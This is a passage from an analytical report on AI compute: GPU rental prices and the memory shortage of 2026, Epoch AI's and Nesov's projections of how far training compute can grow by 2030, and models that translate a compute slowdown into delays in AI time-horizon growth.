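So most of the known substitutes for cheaper transistors can be used up, and only packaging has an obvious way to keep improving for several more generations. This makes a hardware slowdown plausible at some point in the 2030s, but the same reasoning has led to bad forecasts before. Asterisk noted that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, had grown 30-fold in 20 years while computing speed had grown 90,000-fold. It calculated that if bandwidth became the limit, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030. By early 2025,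 GPT-4.5 had reportedly used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Chip designers had relieved the bottleneck with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory layers next to the processor. This memory cost about $120 per gigabyte in 2023, against $3 for ordinary memory, and it made AI chips much more dependent on the few companies that produce memory.

### What a rented hour costs

Many AI developers rent chips from cloud providers and pay by the GPU-hour. The rent covers the chip, the server, the building, electricity, interest and the owner's profit, so it can move in a different direction from the price of a chip.

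The best-known figures for 2026 come from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A developer with $100 million could rent 59 million hours at the old price and 43 million at the new one, or 28% fewer.

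Those two prices are the midpoints of ranges in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which also gives the price history. The middle half of quotes ran from $1.45 to $1.95 in October and from $2.00 to $2.70 in March. The ranges don't overlap, so the increase was larger than the ordinary spread between deals. But it followed a long decline from a midpoint of $3.05 in early 2023, and only returned the midpoint to its level in the spring of 2024.

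The same company's composite index of H100 rental prices barely moved over those five months, from $2.84 to $2.80. The composite combines the surveys with prices that providers post online, which seldom change. When demand rises, providers run out of chips before they raise posted prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February, so the composite was partly based on prices for chips that nobody could rent.

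Rents kept rising after March, most of all for newer chips. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) cites data from Ornn, a company that compiles prices of completed rentals, showing that an hour on a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier. Asianet Newsable, also using Ornn's data, reported that between January and October rents rose 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip), 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

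The price at any moment is much harder to establish. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Indices differ in contract length, cluster size and choice of providers. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median advertised rent of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Some chips in the newest group did not exist in October 2024, so part of the rise reflects a change in what was on offer. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips with fixed specifications, which should eventually make comparisons easier.

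Rents also don't follow peak performance very closely. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and Epoch AI treats the two as one chip. Yet according to Ornn's figures, the H200's rent almost doubled relative to the H100's between January and October, presumably because renters wanted the better memory.

The same is true of Blackwell chips. In late November, the B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and the more powerful B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200's rent was about 3.5 times the H100's October transaction price, but its peak performance is only two to three times as high. If the two indices are roughly comparable, a dollar of rent bought less peak arithmetic on the newer chip. Customers may still have gotten a good deal. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips in 2026 could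 generate 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding models as the H100's generation had a year earlier.

### Memory prices and Nvidia's margin

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rental prices to a memory shortage and a jump in demand, especially from AI agents that work through long tasks. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers, worried about their profits, raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new data centres because the returns looked too low, which left fewer chips to rent as demand was growing.

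The shortage also raised purchase prices. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip for workstations and servers, had a list price of about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia now lists it at $16,000. The chip's performance is the same, so a dollar spent on it buys 46% less computation than at launch. One chip's list price is weak evidence of what large customers pay for other models, but Epoch AI's method would miss this kind of change.

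Nvidia's margin can magnify a rise in costs. At a gross margin of 74.8%, the price is about four times the production cost, so Nvidia would have to raise the price by about four dollars for every extra dollar of memory to keep the same margin. It could instead pass on only the extra dollar and accept a lower margin. Its accounts suggest that it gave up little margin. Tom's Hardware reports that revenue in the quarter to October was 103% higher than a year earlier and net income 105% higher, so profit per dollar of sales had not fallen despite the memory shortage.

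Nvidia has also secured a large share of future memory supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. These contracts protect Nvidia and its customers from further price rises, but may leave less memory for other buyers. They would also keep Nvidia's costs high if the market price of memory fell.

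### Scarcity or stagnation

Computation can stop getting cheaper for two reasons. In a shortage, buyers want more chips than suppliers can deliver, and prices rise above the cost of production. High prices encourage suppliers to build more factories, and prices fall once those open. In a technological stall, engineers can no longer get more performance from a dollar of production cost, so new factories would supply more chips without making them better value.

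The rent of an old chip can help to tell them apart. When technology is advancing, the rent should fall, because newer chips do the same work for less. The H100's contract rent fell about 21% a year between early 2023 and October 2025. In a technological stall, no better chip would replace the old one, so its rent should level off near its cost. A stall alone would not explain a rise of more than a third in five months.

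The costs support the same conclusion. An H100 bought at its 2025 price of $26,000 and used constantly for six years costs about 50 cents an hour. Rent rose by 65 cents an hour between October and March, more than the chip's entire hourly cost. Owners had already bought most of the H100s that were for rent in March, and these had not become more expensive to make, so most of the increase must have gone to the owners as profit.

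Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave a similar account in November. Customers were renewing multiyear contracts for H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rent, and B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* from the Chinese news site IT之家. Nvidia has an interest in making its chips look scarce, and so do companies that sell data on a booming market. But readers can check the conclusion against the profits in Nvidia's accounts.

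Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that older GPUs have also held their value because demand for open models, which anyone can download and run, keeps them useful. The cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. If this argument is right, older chips might keep more of their value even after the shortage ends, and steady rental prices wouldn't necessarily mean that new chips have stopped improving.

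The first signs that the shortage might be easing appeared late in 2026. SpaceX, which rents out AI computing capacity, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It was also offering 50,000 H200s at around $5 an hour, below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53, because Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its lease. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* takes these figures from a SemiAnalysis report that the companies had not confirmed. SemiAnalysis also found that rents on B300 and GB300 contracts fell 10% during November, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*.

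Analysts disagree about how significant this is. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research thinks SpaceX merely brought small customers closer to the price that large ones already paid. It also reports a surplus of capacity in parts of Asia, which it links to new American export restrictions. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that rents are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising for large clusters with fast networks. He has a commercial interest as a seller, but the distinction makes sense because a small block is no use for a frontier training run. Even $10 an hour is almost two and a half times what Ornn reported for a Blackwell chip in April. By early December, rents were no longer rising in every part of the market, but they were still far above their level at the start of the year.

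The 2026 evidence therefore shows scarcity, but it can't show that the technology is still improving at its earlier rate. Epoch AI's series ends before Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. A shortage can also hide a technological stall, because buyers will pay more for a new chip whether or not it cost less to make per unit of performance. If supply has caught up by 2028 or 2029, Nvidia's margins have returned to normal, and new chips still offer no more performance per dollar than the GB300 did in 2025, a technological stall would be the likely cause. Falling margins could also hide a stall for a few years by making chips cheaper while production costs stayed the same.

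While it lasts, a long shortage affects developers much as a stall would. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay in short supply through 2027, and analysts at Bank of America expect demand for AI computing to exceed supply until at least 2029. The largest developers are partly protected because they rent most of their capacity on four- or five-year contracts or buy chips directly. Even a developer that paid the full increase on H100s could make up for it by spending 38% more, which is about three months of spending growth at the recent pace of 3.5-fold a year.

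## Chips, power, data and money: how long compute can keep growing

Developers can make up for expensive chips by spending more, but only while they can get enough chips, electricity, training text and funding. Researchers project how long training runs can keep growing by estimating the supply of each input and finding which is likely to run out first.

### The 2024 projection

The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024). Jaime Sevilla and colleagues examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could physically keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. For each input, they estimated the supply in 2030, the share one leading developer could put into a single run, and the compute this share would provide over two to nine months. These estimates were all uncertain, so they simulated many combinations to get a range for how much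 compute each input would allow. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
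| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | (does not depend on supply) | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

Latency limits a run because some steps have to happen in order. A model must finish training on one batch of text before it starts the next. Within each batch, the model's layers run one at a time, and each takes a fraction of a millisecond no matter how many chips the developer has. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond some size a run cannot finish within nine months.

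Together, the limits allowed a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by 2030, roughly in line with the fourfold trend. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. It did not try to settle whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars the cluster would cost. Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again found that the trends could continue. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

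### Power

Epoch AI calculated the power needed for a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But by 2030, Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, shorter number formats to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Power would therefore have to grow only about 200-fold, to around 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to have about 30 GW in 2030, of which one developer could use about 8 GW for a single run.

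Construction has been faster than that. SemiAnalysis forecast that American AI power demand would rise from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW by 2026, and its article *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) calls the forecast very accurate. SemiAnalysis is judging its own work, but if the forecast is even roughly right, the United States has nearly reached Epoch AI's figure for 2030 four years early. OpenAI alone went from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. It internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

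The forecast power requirement has not changed much. In *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Developers could also split a run between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

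Electricity is slow to obtain but not especially expensive compared with chips. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the power plants it needs would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but new plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten years to build. Some developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site.

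Forecasts of total demand are a poor guide to how much data-centre capacity will be built. McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts current American data-centre construction at the equivalent of almost 30 GW a year. But an announced data centre may not get the power, land, equipment and political permission it needs, as Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*. Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* (2026) reports that grid constraints and high costs have already made forecasters more cautious. Power shortages could slow the industry as a whole and still leave a leading developer with enough power for one very large training run.

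### Chips and memory

A training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the world's supply, so that supply would have to reach about 100 million by 2030. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. The computing power of the AI chips they sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the cumulative total grows at the same rate, it will pass 100 million in late 2027.

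The bottlenecks are the same as in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited production in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Memory now makes up 63% of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Some of the growth came from moving existing manufacturing capacity to AI, which can be done only once. Memory makers converted production lines from ordinary memory, which helps explain the shortage that raised prices in 2026. Nvidia's H100s needed only about 5% of the capacity of one of the advanced manufacturing processes at TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, so there was plenty of capacity to take from phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimated that giving all of TSMC's advanced capacity to AI would raise the limit about tenfold, but growth beyond that depends on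 new factories.

### Human text

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text and would grow by half by 2030. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters in a single pass, which would take about $7.5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected images and video to supply the rest. It counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add about 400 trillion tokens. But the right number of tokens per image or second could be anywhere from 2 to 290, and nobody knows how much video improves a model's reasoning.

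Text looks scarcer now that developers prefer mixture-of-experts models. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, cites measurements showing that a model which uses one in 32 of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. He multiplies this by the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for its largest Llama 3 model, which gives 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 2,800 trillion tokens, several times as many as the indexed web contains.

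Four passes over the data would reduce the requirement to 700 trillion distinct tokens, slightly less than the indexed web should contain by 2030. But much of that text is poor, and one widely used filter discards about 85% of what it processes. Repetition may also hurt performance, since mixture-of-experts models started to get worse at four passes in Jha and colleagues' experiments. If Nesov's ratio is right, developers can't train a model at this scale on human text alone using the design they now prefer.

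Developers could go back to denser models, which need less text but more compute, or they could generate text to train on. Epoch AI estimated, speculatively, that generating good enough text would double the compute a training run needs. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in about five months. A shortage of text would therefore cause only a minor delay if synthetic text could fully replace human text, but the controlled experiments did not show that it could.

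### Why growth could slow before any input runs out

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow because large projects take a long time. It reasons that investors don't know what a thousand times more compute would earn, and buying it all at once would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors are therefore more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next increase.

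Each increase also takes longer to carry out than the one before:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
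| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Suppose, to simplify, that every stage is a tenfold increase in compute and that investors wait for the results of each before funding the next. If the first stage takes one year, the second two and the third three, compute grows tenfold a year, then 3.2-fold, then 2.2-fold. Growth slows even though every stage pays off as well as the last. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

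Better benchmarks could let investors judge a model's worth before products reach customers. Companies can also build data centres faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller than it estimates but doubts that these shortcuts can prevent a slowdown.

Growth in OpenAI's compute spending did not slow in 2026. It was 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the argument, and Epoch AI now puts it at threefold. Anthropic's lenders did not wait for results either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for Google's TPU chips, much of which the lenders arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged. They are paying it out in about 16 stages as equipment is delivered, which protects them if chips don't arrive but not if AI disappoints. This is evidence against the argument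 at the scale of tens of billions of dollars, but the longest delays in the table come with new chip factories, which are a much larger commitment.

### Growing by taking a larger share

A single use of compute can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. For RL training,

$$C_{\text{RL}} = C_{\text{world}} \times s_{\text{dev}} \times s_{\text{train}} \times s_{\text{RL}}$$

where $C_{\text{world}}$ is the world's AI compute, $s_{\text{dev}}$ is the developer's share of it, $s_{\text{train}}$ is the share of the developer's compute that goes to training, and $s_{\text{RL}}$ is the share of training compute that goes to RL. A small share can multiply quickly, but no share can exceed 1.

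Suppose, using invented numbers, that RL takes 1% of a developer's training compute, and that RL compute grows 50-fold a year while total training compute grows fivefold. RL's share would reach 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, RL compute could grow only fivefold a year. In practice the limit would come sooner, because the developer also needs compute for pre-training. Toby Ord expects RL gains to slow because of this limit.

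The compute used for training can grow faster than a developer's total compute in the same way. Epoch AI thinks training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in the total slows.

Developers can also increase their compute by using a larger share of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If both companies grew at that rate while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be using all of it by 2029 or 2030. They can't use all of it, so their growth would have to slow towards the industry's rate before then.

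Once that happens, sustaining fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year from there gives $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. It does not expect compute growth to stop suddenly, because even constant spending would keep adding chips to the existing stock for years.

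### What happens when budgets stop rising

Nesov reaches a similar date by looking at the cost of the largest training systems:

| Year | System | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | $7.2 \times 10^{18}$ | not estimated |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $10^{20}$ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips, at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | $22–28 billion |
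| 2028 | projected | $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projected | not estimated | $770 billion |

Speed grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Costs grew about 2.35-fold a year, and better price-performance accounted for most of the remaining growth in speed. Nesov considers a cost of $140 billion just about plausible for 2028, but he does not think anyone will pay $770 billion in 2030 unless AI has become far more capable by then. If budgets stop rising, speed will grow only as fast as price-performance improves, at about 1.4-fold a year.

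Growing 3.55-fold a year for six years gives $3.55^6 \approx 2{,}000$, which is the total growth from 2022 to 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the same growth takes

$$\frac{\ln 2000}{\ln 1.4} \approx 22.6 \text{ years}$$

so it would last until about 2050. If price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year, it would take 42 years.

Readers of the essay objected that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink in a slowdown, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margins would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would save 2.8 of the more than 22 years needed for the second 2,000-fold increase in compute. The assumption that budgets stop growing completely matters more. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion in 2030, and investment then grows 20% a year. If price-performance also improves 1.4-fold a year, the second increase would take about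 15 years, still more than twice as long as the first.

Nesov also doubts that RL training can make up for slower growth in pre-training. He cites experiments in which RL-trained models solved more problems than the models they started from when each had only a few attempts at a problem. The original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, which suggests that RL had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. But the RL runs were short, at most 450 steps. Later gains in research mathematics also make it less likely that RL only improves reliability, although nobody outside the AI companies can say how much of those gains came from RL.

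### Whether revenue can pay for it

Nesov's limit applies only if AI does not become an enormous commercial success by about 2029. The strongest evidence that it might become one is the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks this revenue as a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, about $65 billion of it from Anthropic and $40 billion from OpenAI.

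These figures are unaudited and come largely from company statements and press reports. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price while OpenAI records only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

Spending is growing quickly too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, according to Epoch AI. The largest cloud companies, which own much of the hardware, made capital investments of $156 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts them on course for $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

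Nesov's limit can be roughly tested by assuming that a developer leases its system for five years instead of buying it, as Anthropic does with its TPUs. At 7% interest, a $140 billion system would cost about $34 billion a year, less than Anthropic already spends on all its compute. A $770 billion system would cost about $188 billion a year, nearly twice the two companies' combined run rate in August. The 2028 system therefore looks affordable for a leading developer, but the 2030 system would require revenue to keep growing very fast for at least another year or two.

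The case that revenue postpones the limit is stronger than it was in 2025. Epoch AI estimates, also from unaudited press reports, that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue that year and spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. That is about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue. Its third-quarter spending in 2026 works out at about 60 cents per dollar of the July run rate. The accounting makes this comparison rough, but the change is large. Debt lets the company spend more. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of borrowing for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

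Revenue from existing models could also keep growing as more people adopt them. If progress and revenue growth stay brisk until August 2027 and progress then stops, You and Bye still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually. Budgets could therefore keep rising for some time after a technical stall, provided investors still thought bigger models were worth the money.

The opposing case starts with the cost of serving customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argues that AI companies have a structural problem with margins, because each new customer needs more compute and the companies often have to buy it before they know what demand will be. Anthropic's figures suggest that revenue has so far grown faster than this cost. But chips that serve customers are not available for training, so in a shortage a successful product can slow the growth of training runs even while its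 revenue funds them.

Borrowing also has limits. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip loan if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the rest, which would be repaid last in a default. Much of the money therefore depends on the credit of suppliers who profit from the sale. Epoch AI projected in June that by the third quarter, five of the largest cloud companies would be investing more than their operations bring in. Cloud executives on a panel hosted by The Information discussed a possible bill of nearly $7 trillion by 2030, and the outlet called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. Cloud companies need that capital, so their executives have a reason to emphasise the shortage.

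Revenue growth may already be slowing. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to nearly double again, although You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this literally. They also calculate that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Unless AI transforms the economy, revenue growth has to slow well before then, and growth in the budgets that depend on it will slow too. Each extra year in which budgets grow 2.35-fold adds as much compute as two and a half years of better price-performance at Nesov's rate.

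## Forecasting models: how much a compute slowdown would delay capabilities

Forecasters need a model to turn compute projections into dates for AI capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built an influential early one in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) and when someone could afford that much. Epoch AI describes her framework as treating compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

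According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra modelled hardware, spending and methods as S-shaped curves that rise quickly and then level off. In her model, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years but levels off by 2100, after a millionfold gain. Spending on a single training run can rise to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She considered her hardware numbers the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

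The dates from Cotra's model depend heavily on its assumptions about compute prices and spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Their answers implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, while Cotra had assumed 2.5 years for both. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that these slower rates move the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because spending grows more slowly. By 2023, however, the superforecasters' near-term forecasts for hardware and spending already looked too low.

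### From compute growth to horizon growth

Cotra had to guess how much compute transformative AI requires. Whitfill and colleagues avoid this by forecasting the time horizon, which METR already measures. They assume that the horizon $Y$ is some function $F(AC)$ of effective compute, which gives the familiar growth equation, with spending and price-performance combined into training compute $C$:

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_A + g_C)$$

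As before, $\gamma$ is the percentage change in the horizon for each 1% change in effective compute.

The growth rate of methods, $g_A$, comes from the model of ideas introduced at the start, in which researchers find better methods by running experiments. Dividing that equation by $A$ gives

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

More experimental compute $E$ raises this rate. Better existing methods lower it, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The rate is steady only when the two effects cancel, so $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, and therefore

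$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

Suppose, finally, that developers always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at a common rate $g$, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

If the coefficient of $g$ is constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. A forecaster can find this coefficient by dividing the horizon's past growth rate by compute's past growth rate, without knowing $\gamma$, $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately. Multiplying the coefficient by compute's future growth rate gives the horizon's future growth rate.

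From 2019 to 2025, compute and the horizon both grew at roughly constant exponential rates, so the ratio of their growth rates was roughly constant too. This is weak evidence that one caused the other, because the same is true of any two quantities that grow exponentially. The number of AI researchers was also growing.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues therefore studied the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of several sizes trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. For most of the comparison, they inferred horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally would.

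A single slope explained most of the variation within each group of data points, with an $R^2$ of 0.906. The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced actual compute with the amount that a well-balanced run would need to reach the same loss, the $R^2$ rose to 0.949.

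The slope, which estimates $\gamma$, is about 0.454. A tenfold increase in effective compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. With a separate estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI, the coefficient of $g$ is 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon should then double every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR originally measured.

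The agreement is encouraging, but the test covers only two families of open models that predate reasoning models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. A curve with diminishing returns fits the same 30 data points slightly better than a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.972, and would mean much slower progress after a slowdown.

### Four slowdowns

Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, with hardware improving 1.4-fold and spending 2.86-fold, and that the horizon doubles every seven months. If hardware gains stop, compute grows only 2.86-fold, and the new doubling time is

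$$7 \times \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 2.86} \approx 9.2 \text{ months}$$

The other cases use the same calculation. The last two columns give the time to go from a 16-hour horizon to one month of work (167 hours), about 3.4 doublings.

| Case | Doubling time, seven-month base | Doubling time, four-month base | 16 hours to one month, seven-month base | 16 hours to one month, four-month base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
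| No slowdown | 7 months | 4 months | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| Hardware gains stop | 9 months | 5 months | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Spending stops growing | 29 months | 16 months | 8.1 years | 4.6 years |
| Capability responds half as strongly to compute | 14 months | 8 months | 3.9 years | 2.3 years |
| Hardware and spending both stop | no growth | no growth | never | never |

Stagnant hardware alone delays capabilities only a little, because spending drives most of the growth in compute. Halving $\gamma$, the response to compute, causes a longer delay than an end to hardware progress. If both happen, the effects compound, and the horizon's doubling time rises from the base of seven months to 18 months.

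These are long-run rates, which could take years to reach. When compute growth slows, researchers still have easier ideas left to find, so methods improve faster than the steady-state formula implies. With the constants above and $\beta$ set to 1 for illustration, the doubling time would be about 11 months just after spending stopped growing and would then lengthen towards 29 months. If compute stopped growing completely, methods would still become 7.6 times as efficient over five years, which would make the horizon 2.5 times as long. The seven-month trend would have made it about 380 times as long, so growth of 2.5 times might be hard to distinguish from a true stall.

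The four-month base is closer to recent measurements but doesn't fit the theory well. If compute grew fourfold a year throughout, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth rose from about 0.86 to 1.5, but it should be constant under the model, so something else must have changed. RL training and longer reasoning may have raised $\gamma$, in which case the four-month column is roughly right. They may instead have made up for slower growth elsewhere by taking a larger share of compute, which can happen only once, so the column would be too optimistic. AI systems may also have started to speed up research, in which case the compute-only model is missing an input.

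### OpenAI's own projection

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI. They reconstructed its research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then extended the series to 2030 using OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that hardware would keep improving at its past rate. In this projection, compute stays near its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

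AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the compute trend continued. At 80% reliability the delay grows to seven years, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its doublings have to happen after the slowdown. In the case above where spending stops growing, each remaining doubling takes 22 months longer than before. If the 80% horizon is two doublings behind, as the figures for Claude Mythos Preview suggest, its delay is 3.6 years longer than the 50% horizon's.

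Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues used the curved fit, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

OpenAI's compute plans have grown since that projection, and its spending on compute is set to triple in 2026. That is only slightly faster than the 2.86-fold growth in the worked cases, so it mainly confirms the fast part of the projection. The delay shrinks only if the larger plans keep compute growing quickly after 2028. Each extra year of fourfold compute growth, instead of the 1.4-fold growth from hardware alone, brings every later milestone forward by about three years. If OpenAI only reaches its 2030 spending level sooner, earlier milestones arrive sooner but the horizon in 2030 hardly changes.

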